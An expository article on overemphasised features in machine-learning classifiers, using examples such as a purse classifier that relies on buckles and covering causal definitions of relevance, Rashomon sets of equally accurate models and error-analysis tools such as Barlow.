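# Overemphasised causal features: when a model relies too much on one relevant cue and fails without it

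## Two ways of relying on the wrong thing

In machine learning, an overemphasised feature is a real property of the object a model should recognise, but the model relies on it so heavily that it neglects other good evidence and fails when that property is missing. The standard example is a model that recognises purses mainly by their buckles. A better-known fault is relying on something unrelated to the object, such as the grass under a cow. The two faults look much alike from outside, because the model does well until the property it relies on is missing, and much of the literature treats them as one.

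These models are mostly classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a pair of sentences, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on correctly labelled examples (the training set) instead of writing rules for it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs match those labels as often as possible. Engineers then report the model's accuracy, the share of examples it gets right, on a test set that wasn't used in training.

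Accuracy measures how often a model's answers are right, not how it reaches them. A model can use any property of the input that helps predict the label as a cue (researchers usually say "feature"). In a picture of a cow, the cues include the horns, the muzzle, the outline of the body and the pasture. The horns are a relevant cue because they are part of what makes "cow" the correct label. The pasture is a spurious cue because it correlates with the label in the data but has no part in making it correct.

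Ordinary training doesn't mark that difference. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) uses the running example of a network learning to separate waterbirds from landbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. Most of the waterbirds have water behind them, so the background predicts the label well, and networks often learn to rely on it. The test set rarely reveals this. As Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in their *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, it usually comes from the same source as the training set and has the same accidental regularities, so accuracy stays high until someone uses the model elsewhere.

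When a classifier makes a mistake, it helps to know which kind. If a photograph shows a purse and the classifier returns another label, that is a miss, or false negative, for the class "purse". If the photograph shows a belt and the classifier returns "purse", that is a false alarm, or false positive, for the same class. When the classifier must choose exactly one label, every mistake is both, so labelling a purse "mailbag" is a miss for purses and a false alarm for mailbags.

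Most of the relevant studies use one of two tasks. One is classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, many of them narrow (purse, syringe, Rhodesian ridgeback), and roughly 1,300 training pictures per class. The other is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Given "A man is playing a guitar on stage", the sentence "A man is making music" follows, "The man is asleep" contradicts it, and "The man is famous" is neutral. The cues in this task include words, word order and the overlap between the two sentences. Language models, including larger ones, have made errors on it because of misleading sentence patterns, according to the description of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

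### The 2021 definition

The term comes from Singla, Nushi and colleagues' *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2021). They built an error-analysis tool, Barlow, which looks for groups of images on which a classifier fails unusually often and shows engineers the visual feature whose presence or absence distinguishes each group. They ran it on a standard ImageNet network and divided the failures it found into two types.

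A spurious correlation, in their wording, involves a feature that is "causally unrelated to the desired class" but likely to occur alongside it. For example, plates in photographs tend to have food on them, but a classifier should still recognise an empty plate. An overemphasised feature is causally related to the class, but is one "where the model gives excessive importance for classification, disregarding the other relevant features", so the model cannot predict correctly when the feature is absent from the image. Their example is a model that fails to recognise a purse without its buckle. They measured this case, along with the markings on syringes, but used the plate only as an illustration. The spurious correlations they measured include swimsuits with water and monasteries with greenery.

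The second definition has three conditions in it, and each of them rules something out.

"Causally related to the class" is a loose phrase, since a buckle does not cause a bag to be a purse, and many purses have none. It is best read as meaning that the buckle, unlike the food, is part of the object the label names, and part of what a person might point to when asked why the label is right. Whether a cue meets this condition therefore depends on the task. Steinmann and colleagues observe that if the aim were to sort birds by where they live, the background would be the relevant cue and the bird's own features the spurious one. Someone has to decide what the label should mean before anyone can say which fault a model has. Singla and colleagues accept this. Their tool finds the feature, but human experts still have to tell the two types apart.

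Under the condition about excessive importance, relying heavily on a good cue is a fault only when other good cues are available and the model makes little use of them. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, give a cleaner example than the purse. A swan's head, neck and wings should each be enough to identify it, and a person who cannot see the head can use the others. A trained model may depend on just one of these parts in a given picture and switch to another class when that part is removed. But if two species of bird differ only in a bar on the wing, a classifier that confuses them when the bar is hidden has not neglected any other cue, because there was none to use. The 2021 definition gives no threshold for how much importance is excessive.

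Finally, the model has to fail when the cue is absent. A classifier might give the buckle a great deal of weight and still classify a plain purse correctly, in which case the heavy weighting is not yet a fault. This is the one condition that an experimenter can check directly, by finding or making purses without buckles. However, a buckle can be absent from the image either because the purse has none or because the buckle faces away from the camera.

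Suppose a toy classifier adds up points for the cues it finds and answers "purse" at three points or more. It gives four points for a buckle, one for a handle and one for a flap. A purse with all three scores six, but without the buckle it scores only two, so the classifier misses it even though the handle and flap are visible. A belt with a buckle but no handle or flap scores four, so the classifier labels it a purse. The same imbalance therefore causes false alarms as well as misses, though the 2021 definition mentions only failures in the cue's absence. If each cue is worth two points instead, any two are enough. The classifier now accepts the purse without a buckle, which scores four, and rejects the belt, which scores two, while the buckle still counts as much as each of the other cues. Real networks are not this tidy, but a repair should ideally produce something like the second set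 of weights.

### Why the remedies differ

An ideal plate classifier would give the same answer whether or not there was food on the plate. An ideal purse classifier, however, would use buckles, because a buckle is evidence for a purse and sometimes the best evidence in a cluttered picture. It would also need to learn the handle, the flap and the general shape.

The proposals of Singla and colleagues follow this line. For the spurious cues, they suggest adding training pictures that break the association, with swimsuits and monasteries against varied backgrounds and Rhodesian ridgebacks without a collar. For the buckle and the syringe markings, they suggest masking, or covering, the cue in training images so that the model has to use what remains. Taken literally, though, masking every buckle in the training set would leave the model with none to learn from, and it would ignore buckles altogether.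 For the model to keep using the cue while learning others, some pictures have to stay intact. Chen and colleagues therefore train on the original picture and a masked copy together.

An engineer who confuses the two faults might treat the buckle like the food and set its points in the toy classifier to zero, leaving two each for the handle and the flap. The classifier would then recognise the plain purse, but it would miss a purse that shows its buckle and handle while an arm covers the flap, because that purse would score only two. With two points for every cue, it would have scored four. This mistake matters in practice because several standard repairs work by suppressing a cue. Among the methods that Delzer and Bender compare, one removes the direction associated with an unwanted cue from the network's internal representation, and another adds a penalty for sensitivity to that cue. Such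 methods are appropriate for a hospital's marker on a chest X-ray, but applied to the buckle they would remove good evidence.

The opposite mistake does less damage, but it fixes only part of the problem. Suppose an engineer trains a plate classifier to recognise plates without food but lets it keep treating food as evidence of a plate. The classifier may well stop missing empty plates, but it could still produce false alarms, such as detecting a plate under a sandwich in somebody's hand.

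### One name for both

Later writing mostly does not distinguish the two. The usual terms for both are "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans", after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a recent survey, describes spurious correlations as links between labels and "non-essential features", such as background, texture and secondary objects. Background and secondary objects, like the food on the plate, are separate from the object being classified, but texture is often part of it. An elephant's wrinkled hide is part of the elephant, and a network that identifies elephants by hide while neglecting trunk and ears has much the same fault as the purse classifier. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai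 and Zhang, 2026) describes the corresponding false positive, a hairless cat classified as an elephant because of its skin, and also calls this a shortcut.

The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* also counts it as a shortcut when a model uses certain keywords to judge the sentiment of a text, or whether one sentence follows from another. Some keywords are accidents of the data, but others are relevant. "Dreadful" in a film review is very often part of what makes the review negative. A model that misjudges "not dreadful at all" has relied on a relevant word and ignored the words around it.

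The merger is reasonable for someone who only wants to know whether a model's accuracy will survive in a new setting. The survey calls these correlations spurious because they tend to change when the data change, and that can be as true of a buckle as of a lawn, since next year's purses may close with a zip. But a single heading is not adequate for deciding what the model should do with the cue afterwards.

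Stricter definitions, by contrast, exclude the buckle. Steinmann and colleagues say a model takes a shortcut when it relies on spurious features instead of relevant ones, but the purse classifier relies on a relevant one. Yet their catalogue of shortcut remedies includes a method by Asgari and colleagues that masks whatever features matter most to a trained model, so that further training makes it explore others. This method works as well on a relevant feature like the buckle as on a spurious one like a lawn. *When more precision is worse* (2026) sorts failures by whether a model uses irrelevant features in addition to the relevant ones or in place of them, and a model that uses too few relevant features fits neither description. A classifier that recognises purses by the buckle alone also already meets the goal that Delzer and Bender find in at least five research communities with separate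 vocabularies, which is for models to rely on causally relevant features and not on confounding signals.

Even Singla and colleagues, who drew the distinction, do not apply it consistently. In the caption for their five main examples, which include the purse and the syringe, they attribute the failures to spurious correlations. When they discuss the purse in detail, they describe the buckle feature as "correlated, not causal", contrary to their own definition. The phrase could also mean only that their analysis found that failures went along with missing buckles and did not show that the missing buckles caused them, which would be a fair caution.

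Chen and colleagues describe shortcut learning in the usual terms, then identify a further problem "beyond such shortcuts", in which models score well after learning only a few of the cues that would each be enough. Few others make this distinction so clearly, so much of the evidence about relevant cues appears in papers about shortcuts, alongside irrelevant cues such as lawns and hospital markers. Readers therefore have to judge whether each cue is part of what the label means.

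## When a cue is relevant, and when reliance on it is excessive

For text, we can test fairly exactly whether a cue is part of what a label means by changing the cue and seeing whether the correct label changes too. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) express this idea as two probabilities in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* They use the probabilities to classify cues, but they also help with the harder question of how much reliance on a relevant cue is too much.

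### Necessity and sufficiency

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to an example that has both the cue and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if someone replaced the cue and left everything else alone. The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to an example that has neither, and it is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label. In symbols:

PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, C = c, Y = y )

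PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, C = c, Y ≠ y )

X is the cue and x is a particular value of it, such as the word "not". C is the rest of the input and Y is the correct label. Y(X = x) is the label the example would have if someone set the cue to x. The vertical bar means "given that".

"Spielberg's new film is brilliant" is a positive review. It stays positive with any other director's name in it, and adding Spielberg's name to a bad review doesn't make it a good one, so the name's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are both close to zero. The word "not", however, has a high probability of necessity. If the first sentence is "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", then "The differential will not grow" contradicts it, and the contradiction disappears when another word replaces "not". The word's probability of sufficiency is low, because adding "not" to a sentence seldom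 creates a contradiction. For example, if a man is playing a guitar on stage, "The man is famous" and "The man is not famous" are both neutral.

Both probabilities depend on the context. A film's title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic" it determines the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues therefore average over contexts. To estimate necessity in natural language inference, they had a language model replace the cue in 20 randomly chosen examples and then relabelled the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation words, 0.7 for heavy word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The exact figures are unreliable with so few examples, but punctuation clearly differs from the other two.

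Joshi and colleagues nonetheless call both the director's name and "not" spurious. They define a cue's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency, so any cue that can't always produce the label by itself is spurious to some degree. They admit that this may be too strict for language, where context can alter the effect of almost any word. The definition also gives one name to two cues that need opposite treatment, as the word "shortcut" does. Only the probability of necessity separates them. In their experiments, erasing a necessary cue from a model's internal representation hurt its accuracy much more than erasing an irrelevant one.

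A cue can be removed by hiding it or by replacing it, and only replacing it can change the correct label. Joshi and colleagues illustrate necessity by blanking out "not" and putting a question mark where the label was, because nobody can tell whether "The differential will ____ grow" contradicts the first sentence. The original label still holds, but the reader no longer has the information needed to determine it. In their formula, however, another word, such as "surely", replaces "not", and the label changes.

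Likewise, when a buckle faces away from the camera, its absence from the image is no evidence about the label. But a visible zip where the buckle would be is some evidence against "purse", provided that purses have buckles more often than the alternatives do.

### Testing the definitions on a buckle

Few researchers define relevance this carefully. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more objected to a correlation because it would not hold on new data (44%) or because it was irrelevant to the task (36%). Relevance also depends on the task. Bell and Wang give the example of an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a freshly caught fish. Only the fish counts as relevant, because the photograph is labelled "tench" and ImageNet has no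 label for "angler".

The purse buckle is a good test for any definition of relevance, because only some purses have one. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), for example, calls a visual feature "core" if it is always part of the object's definition. Taken literally, this excludes the buckle. It probably also excludes the handle and the flap, because a clutch bag has no handle and many purses have no flap.

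But the crowd workers who sorted the features didn't have to apply the word "always". Singla and Feizi showed them five images with the feature highlighted and asked whether it was part of the main object, part of a separate object or part of the background. Five workers judged each feature, and the majority decided. They marked 160 of 1,160 features as spurious, including the food on plates and the keys around a space bar. They would very likely have judged a buckle to be part of the main object. For overemphasised features, the workers' question is a better test than the written definition because it allows for parts that an object only sometimes has.

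In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue for a much stricter rule, that no single word in a language-understanding task should carry any information about the label. With two labels, each should have a probability of 0.5 given any one word, so "amazing" should appear as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. Real data break this rule, which Gardner and colleagues model as the result of selective discarding. If collectors discard a share r of the negative reviews that contain "amazing", the chance that a remaining review with the word is positive rises from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r). Discarding half of them raises it to two thirds, and collecting more reviews in the same way doesn't lower it.

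Gardner and colleagues limit this rule to language understanding. They concede that it makes sense for a system meant only to classify reviews accurately to use "amazing", and a purse classifier is that kind of system. If the rule were applied to photographs, the buckle would be spurious, but so would the handle and the flap, because each of them makes "purse" more likely. The rule could not separate the buckle from the food on a plate, because it would count every informative cue as spurious.

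The rule has problems even for language. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "The pizza was amazing", written by reviewers who happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then correlate with positive reviews, so the rule treats them the same. Yet changing "pizza" to "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

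A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose a set of reviews contains "was delicious", "wasn't delicious", "was disappointing" and "wasn't disappointing" in equal numbers. Half of the reviews with "delicious" are positive, and so are half of those with "wasn't", so neither word predicts the label by itself, but changing either one flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness has no meaningful definition without knowledge of the task.

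In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) build in that knowledge by having an analyst first name some information, Z, that should not affect the prediction. They call the correlation between Z and the label "purely spurious" if, once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not influence, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

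In one of their examples, the label is how many readers marked a product review as helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Perhaps books get more positive reviews than other products, and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. If this fully explains the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness, the correlation is purely spurious. If enthusiastic reviewers also write longer and more detailed reviews, the correlation is not purely spurious, because the detail helps readers.

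This definition fits the buckle badly. An analyst who wants the classifier to use buckles would never choose the buckle as Z. If they did, anyone who knew Z would already know whether there was a buckle, so seeing it would add almost no information, and the correlation would technically count as purely spurious. Joshi and colleagues use the term more simply, to mean a correlation without any causal link between cue and label. By that definition, the food on the plate is purely spurious, but the buckle arguably is not, because it is part of the object.

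Necessity and sufficiency also don't single out the buckle as relevant. A purse is still a purse if its buckle is replaced with a zip, and a suitcase with an added buckle is still a suitcase, so both probabilities are close to zero, as they were for the director's name. The purse keeps its label because its other features make it a purse. Necessity is normally low for any cue with good substitutes, and an overemphasised feature has them by definition. Low scores on both probabilities therefore don't show that a part of an object is irrelevant, and the crowd workers' question is a more useful guide for such parts.

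### Comparing the model with the label

For the buckle, the two probabilities are more helpful when one calculates them for both the correct label and the model's output. Joshi and colleagues define them only for the label, so this comparison is an inference from their work. One can easily obtain the model's version by replacing or adding the cue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

If replacing the cue changes the model's answer more often than it changes the correct label, the model treats the cue as more necessary than it is and misses purses without buckles. If adding the cue makes the model output the label more often than it makes that label correct, the model treats the cue as more sufficient than it is and produces false positives, as the toy classifier did with the belt.

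A model can make both mistakes with one cue, even a cue as necessary as "not". A model that answers "contradiction" whenever it finds a "not" treats the word as sufficient, and it will get "The man is not famous" wrong. It may also treat the word as more necessary than it is. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a woman who was happy in the first sentence and "angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" in the second. The contradiction comes from "angrily", so it would remain if she angrily remarked that this will surely work, but a model that relies on finding a "not" would miss it.

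Joshi and colleagues come close to making the same comparison. They write that relying on a necessary cue is undesirable only when the model ignores other necessary cues. For future work, they suggest training models to match how necessary and sufficient each cue is in the process that generates the data.

However, matching the label exactly is too strict a standard for photographs. The correct label depends on what the object is, but the model has only the picture to go on. Because a picture is imperfect evidence, the model will sometimes change its answer when a cue disappears, even though the object is the same, and this change is sometimes justified.

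### An example with three cues

Suppose half the photographs in a set show purses and half show other objects. A buckle appears on 90% of the purses and 10% of the other objects, so labelling a photograph "purse" only when it shows a buckle is right 90% of the time. A handle and a flap each appear on 80% of the purses and 20% of the other objects, so using either one alone in the same way is right 80% of the time. Within each group, the three cues occur independently.

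The ideal predictor weighs each cue by how much it changes the odds. A buckle multiplies the odds of a purse by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1), and its absence divides them by nine. The handle and the flap each multiply or divide the odds by four. Together they can outweigh the buckle, since four times four is 16, but neither can alone. The best rule is therefore to give the answer that at least two of the three cues support.

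This rule is right when all three cues are right (57.6% of photographs), when the buckle and just one other cue are right (28.8%), and when only the buckle is wrong (6.4%). In total, it is right for 92.8% of photographs, compared with 90% for a predictor that uses only the buckle.

An engineer could easily overlook a difference of 2.8 percentage points. In some subsets of the photographs the difference is much larger:

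| Photographs | Errors of the ideal predictor | Errors of the buckle-only predictor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.2% | 10% |
| Purses with a buckle | 4% | 0% |
| Purses without a buckle | 36% | 100% |
| Other objects with a buckle | 36% | 100% |
| All, with the buckle hidden | 20% | 50% |

The ideal predictor recognises a purse without a buckle only if it has both a handle and a flap, which is true of 64% of them (0.8 times 0.8). It misses the other 36%, compared with 4% of the purses that do have buckles. A predictor should become less accurate when it loses good evidence, so this ninefold rise doesn't show that the ideal predictor overemphasises the buckle, though an engineer might well think it does. The buckle-only predictor does rely too much on the buckle, because it misses every purse without one, when a better use of the same photographs would miss only 36%.

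The comparison between output and label has the same problem. Among the purses with buckles that the ideal predictor recognises, removing the buckle would change its answer for a third, although all of them would still be purses. The buckle-only predictor would change its answer every time. The buckle can therefore be more necessary for a sensible model's output than it is for the label. Excessive reliance has to mean more reliance than a good reference predictor would show.

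Hidden buckles need a separate reference figure. If someone covers the place where a buckle would be in every photograph, the ideal predictor uses the handle and the flap, guesses at random when they disagree, and is right 80% of the time. The buckle-only predictor can only guess, so it is right half the time. The ideal predictor misses 20% of the purses whose buckles are hidden, compared with 36% of the purses that have no buckle.

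A predictor that treats a hidden buckle as absent, but otherwise follows the ideal rule, also scores 80% overall. It misses 36% of the purses and wrongly labels only 4% of the other objects as purses, whereas the ideal predictor gets 20% of each group wrong. Ordinary image classifiers receive no separate signal that a cue is hidden, so a test that hides buckles and a test that uses purses without buckles may give different results for the same model.

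Whether reliance is excessive also depends on how the other cues are related. Suppose the handle and the flap always appear together, so the second adds no information to the first. Together they provide only as much evidence as one cue, which can't outweigh the buckle. The buckle-only predictor is then ideal. It still misses every purse without a buckle, but its reliance isn't excessive, at least for photographs like these, because the other evidence is too weak to justify a different answer.

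### Equally accurate models as a reference

Nobody knows the ideal predictor for real photographs, so a model's reliance on a cue has to be compared with something else. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) proposes comparing the model with others that predict about equally well. It first defines "model reliance" for a single model as the error after scrambling a cue divided by the ordinary error. Scrambling gives each example the cue value of another example picked at random, so the cue stays as common as before but no longer carries any information about the label. A value of 1 means that the model doesn't rely on the cue, and a value of 2 means that its error doubles when the cue is scrambled.

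In the three-cue example, scrambling the buckle raises the ideal predictor's error from 7.2% to 20%, a reliance of about 2.8, and the buckle-only predictor's error from 10% to 50%, a reliance of 5. We can't tell from either number alone whether the reliance is excessive.

Fisher and colleagues then consider every model of a chosen type whose error is within a fixed tolerance of a reference model's error. They call this a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. "Model class reliance" is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance within the set. If even the highest value is low, engineers can drop the cue with little increase in error. Every good model of that type relies heavily on the cue if even the lowest value is high.

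The three-cue example is small enough to work out in full. Three cues that are each present or absent give eight combinations, so 256 possible rules assign a fixed answer to each combination. Only four of them come within three percentage points of the best accuracy, and their reliance on the buckle ranges from 2.8 to 5. Even the lowest value is well above 1, so a good rule has to rely on the buckle quite heavily. The buckle-only rule relies on it most, and that reliance can reasonably be called excessive because other rules do at least as well with less.

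In the version where the handle and the flap always appear together, only the buckle-only rule comes within three points of the best. The range shrinks to the single value 5, so the reliance that was excessive before is now unavoidable for a rule to stay within that margin.

The result depends on the chosen tolerance and the type of model. With a tolerance of two points instead of three, the buckle-only rule in the original example no longer counts as equally accurate, and the range ends at about 4.1. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) compares a collection of near-best models of several types with one made up only of decision trees. It reports that most of the trees gave one feature either almost no importance or almost the maximum, while many models in the mixed collection fell in between. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) finds that existing measures of importance across sets of near-best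 models are statistically unstable.

Scrambling can produce combinations of cues that never occur in reality, so Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version that scrambles a cue only among examples with the same values of the other cues. This version measures how much a model relies on information that the other cues can't supply, but it is poor at detecting overemphasis. In the three-cue example, it gives 2.8 for the ideal predictor and 2.9 for the buckle-only one. The scores are close because most objects with both a handle and a flap are purses with buckles, so exchanging buckles among them usually changes nothing.

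The main obstacle for image classifiers is computation. Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate the range for linear models and some more flexible ones, but left neural networks as an open problem. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) presents the first method for approximating a Rashomon set in computer vision. The method applies to networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with learned examples. In *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Feng, Zhang and colleagues still regard the full set as intractable for neural networks and instead look for a small, varied selection from it.

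Feng and colleagues train several models together on top of one shared network. Each model first predicts named properties of the picture, such as a bird's wing pattern or beak shape, and then works out the class from those. The training objective holds down the error of the worst model and penalises models for predicting similar properties. The resulting models had similar accuracy but differed more in the properties they used than models from simpler methods did. More generally, equally accurate models can put a picture in the same class using different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "decision-basis multiplicity".

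A selection of this kind can reveal excessive reliance but can't rule it out. If it contains a model that is as accurate as the one under examination but relies less on the beak, the heavy reliance on the beak was avoidable. If it doesn't, the search may have missed such a model.

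## What error analysis finds

Most engineers have one trained model rather than a varied set of equally accurate ones, so they usually start with its mistakes. Error analysis groups these mistakes by what the inputs have in common. If a classifier misses 40% of the purses without a visible buckle but only 20% of the others, its use of buckles is worth investigating. This analysis requires no edited pictures or retraining. However, purses without a visible buckle may also be smaller or partly hidden, and either difference could explain the extra mistakes.

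### How Barlow groups mistakes

To sort mistakes by cue, an engineer has to know which cues each picture contains, but ImageNet comes only with class labels. Singla and colleagues therefore designed their tool, Barlow, to take the cues from a second, adversarially trained network. In adversarial training, an algorithm alters each picture slightly, in whatever way most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered picture correctly. People find the internal features of networks trained this way easier to interpret.

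The second network's last layer before the output holds 2,048 numbers for each picture. Each number is a feature that rises when a certain visual pattern is present. To name the pattern, people look at the pictures where the feature is highest, heatmaps of the responsible region, and copies altered to amplify the pattern. The second network may be different from the model being examined, so a feature describes what is in the picture, not necessarily what the examined model uses.

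Barlow then works through one class at a time:

1. It collects either all the pictures whose correct label is "purse", where every mistake is a miss, or all the pictures that the model labels "purse", where every mistake is a false alarm.
2. It keeps the 20 features that give the most information about whether the model is wrong.
3. It fits a decision tree that predicts the mistakes from those features. The tree divides the pictures with questions such as "Is feature 1456 below 0.3641?" and asks at most three in a row, so that people can read it.
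4. For each final group, or leaf, it calculates the error rate (the share of the leaf's pictures that the model gets wrong) and the error coverage (the share of all the mistakes that fall in that leaf).

Singla and colleagues rank leaves by error rate times error coverage, so that a few very difficult pictures don't come first. They also counted the classes that had a leaf with an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class's own and at least 20% of the class's mistakes. For a standard network, a single question produced such a leaf in 60% of ImageNet's classes when they grouped pictures by correct label, but in only 21% when they grouped them by the model's answer.

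### Purses, pitchers and monasteries

The standard network, a ResNet-50, misses 30.85% of purses. It misses 41.79% of those where the buckle feature is weak, and these misses make up 64% of all the missed purses. It follows that the buckle feature is weak for about 47% of purses and that the network misses 21% of the rest, so the error rate roughly doubles when the feature is weak.

The table gives the same figures for some other classes. The column for a strong feature is calculated from the published numbers.

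| Class | Feature | Missed overall | Missed when the feature is weak | Missed when it is strong | Share of misses with a weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purse | buckle | 31% | 42% | 21% | 64% |
| Pitcher | handle | 34% | 63% | 22% | 55% |
| Baseball | stitching | 11% | 30% | 0.5% | 97% |
| Trench coat | light colour | 13% | 32% | 4% | 82% |
| Monastery | greenery | 39% | 63% | 32% | 35% |

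The purse is the standard example of an overemphasised feature, but it is the weakest case in the table. The network still recognises 58% of the purses with a weak buckle feature, so it must be using other cues. Error should also rise somewhat whenever good evidence is missing, as the three-cue example showed.

The baseball result is more striking, because the network almost never misses a baseball when the stitching feature is strong, and nearly all its misses occur when the feature is weak. But stitching is hard to see when the ball is a small white dot in a picture of a match, and such a ball would be hard to recognise by any cue. The table can't show whether the network relies too much on stitching or the balls are too small to recognise. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is correlational and name causal studies as a next step.

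The analysis used ImageNet's training pictures because each class has only 50 validation pictures. The error rates are therefore for pictures the network had already learned from, and they may differ on new ones. Picking the most informative of 2,048 features also exaggerates the gaps somewhat, though the 21-point gap for purses is far too large to be chance.

Singla and colleagues also examined an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its top-ranked leaf for purses involved a feature they named "strings". The network missed 93% of purses when this feature was weak and 73% overall. Two networks trained on the same collection can have different weak points for the same class, which suggests that a model trained on these purse photographs doesn't have to depend on buckles. The comparison is rough, though, because the second network is much worse at recognising purses.

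The evidence about syringe markings differs because it comes from grouping pictures by the model's answer. When the standard network answers "syringe", it is wrong 20% of the time overall and 35% of the time when the markings feature is weak. This pattern doesn't support Singla and colleagues' listing of the markings as overemphasised, because a model that relied entirely on markings would never answer "syringe" without them and so could not make such mistakes. In the three-cue example, the buckle-only predictor never answers "purse" without a buckle, but the ideal predictor does if it sees both a handle and a flap. That combination without a buckle occurs in 6.4% of the purses and 3.6% of the other objects, and the two groups are equally large, so 36% of these "purse" answers are wrong, compared with 4% of its "purse" answers when there is a buckle. Better evidence of overemphasis would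 be the model answering "syringe" for other objects that have markings, such as thermometers.

### Deciding which fault it is

The error rate for pitchers rises by 28 points when the handle feature is weak, and the rate for monasteries rises by 25 points when the greenery feature is weak. Someone has to inspect the features to determine that the handle is part of the pitcher and the greenery isn't part of the monastery, because the error rates don't show this. The trench coat is harder to judge, since colour is a property of the coat but many trench coats are dark.

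Singla and colleagues tried Barlow with 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft in one-hour sessions. Each participant examined two groups of pictures, one from a set with easily described features and one chosen at random. All of them could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. They then had to say whether each feature was necessary for the task or a spurious correlation.

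One participant thought a feature for seat belts looked like a hair detector and said the model should not use it. Another saw that a model was concentrating on a dog's face, an overemphasised feature, and suggested the remedy of making it use the legs and hair as well. To fix the mistakes, participants most often proposed collecting more data.

The question doesn't cover features like the buckle, which is neither necessary for a purse nor spurious. The study also didn't check whether the participants were right about the features or the failures. Singla and colleagues proposed masking buckles in the training pictures but didn't retrain a network to see whether that would help.

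### Checking what people conclude

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people's descriptions of a model's failures were accurate. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and used two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot, to find groups of pictures on which it often failed. Fifteen computer-science students saw 20 pictures from each group and described where they thought the network did badly. For comparison, they also saw random selections of mistakes. The researchers then gathered more pictures that fitted each description and measured the network's accuracy on them.

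A description counted as correct if accuracy on pictures matching it was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the class as a whole. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for Domino's groups, 49% for PlaneSpot's and 35% for the random mistakes, and only Domino's advantage over random mistakes was statistically significant. By the same standard, descriptions based on the pitcher's handle and the monastery's greenery would pass, but one based on the purse's missing buckle would fail because the error rate without the buckle is only 11 points above the class average.

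Students were no more likely to describe a group correctly when it looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for the two tools' groups overall. Three students saw each group, and for 75% of the tools' groups, at least one gave a different description from the others.

Johnson and colleagues attribute the misleading groups to how the tools choose pictures. A tool that searches for mistakes may return 20 purses without buckles that the network missed and leave out hundreds of similar purses that it recognised. Barlow is less prone to this problem because its leaf includes every purse with a weak buckle feature, whether or not the network recognised it. But people still name the feature from a few examples, and they can choose the wrong name.

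A description can also be true but too narrow. If a model fails on all purses without buckles, a tool might find only the leather ones. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) therefore measures both precision (how much of the group a tool finds is in a real area of failure) and recall (how much of that area the group covers). The leather group would have perfect precision but low recall. Both measures require knowing the real areas of failure in advance, which is rarely possible outside an experiment.

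Engineers can now test a suspicion about a text model on many more examples without labelling them by hand. SemSlicer, presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), uses a language model to mark every example in a dataset that fits a description. In the paper's main example, an engineer suspects that a classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about Muslims as toxic. A search for "muslim" or "islam" misses comments that mention only Saudi Arabia or Turkey, but a language model can find them. An engineer could also use this method to collect film reviews that use "dreadful" in a positive sense. The language model makes some labelling errors, but its labels don't have to be perfect to show whether accuracy is lower on the marked examples.

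### The cue without the object

The toy purse classifier misses some purses and also labels a belt "purse". Examining the missed purses doesn't reveal the second kind of mistake, which an engineer finds by testing pictures that contain the cue but not a purse.

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) report an example from ImageNet. About 15% of the dataset's hummingbird training pictures show a bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. The researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds and found some that four networks all labelled "hummingbird". Some of these showed bees on the feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

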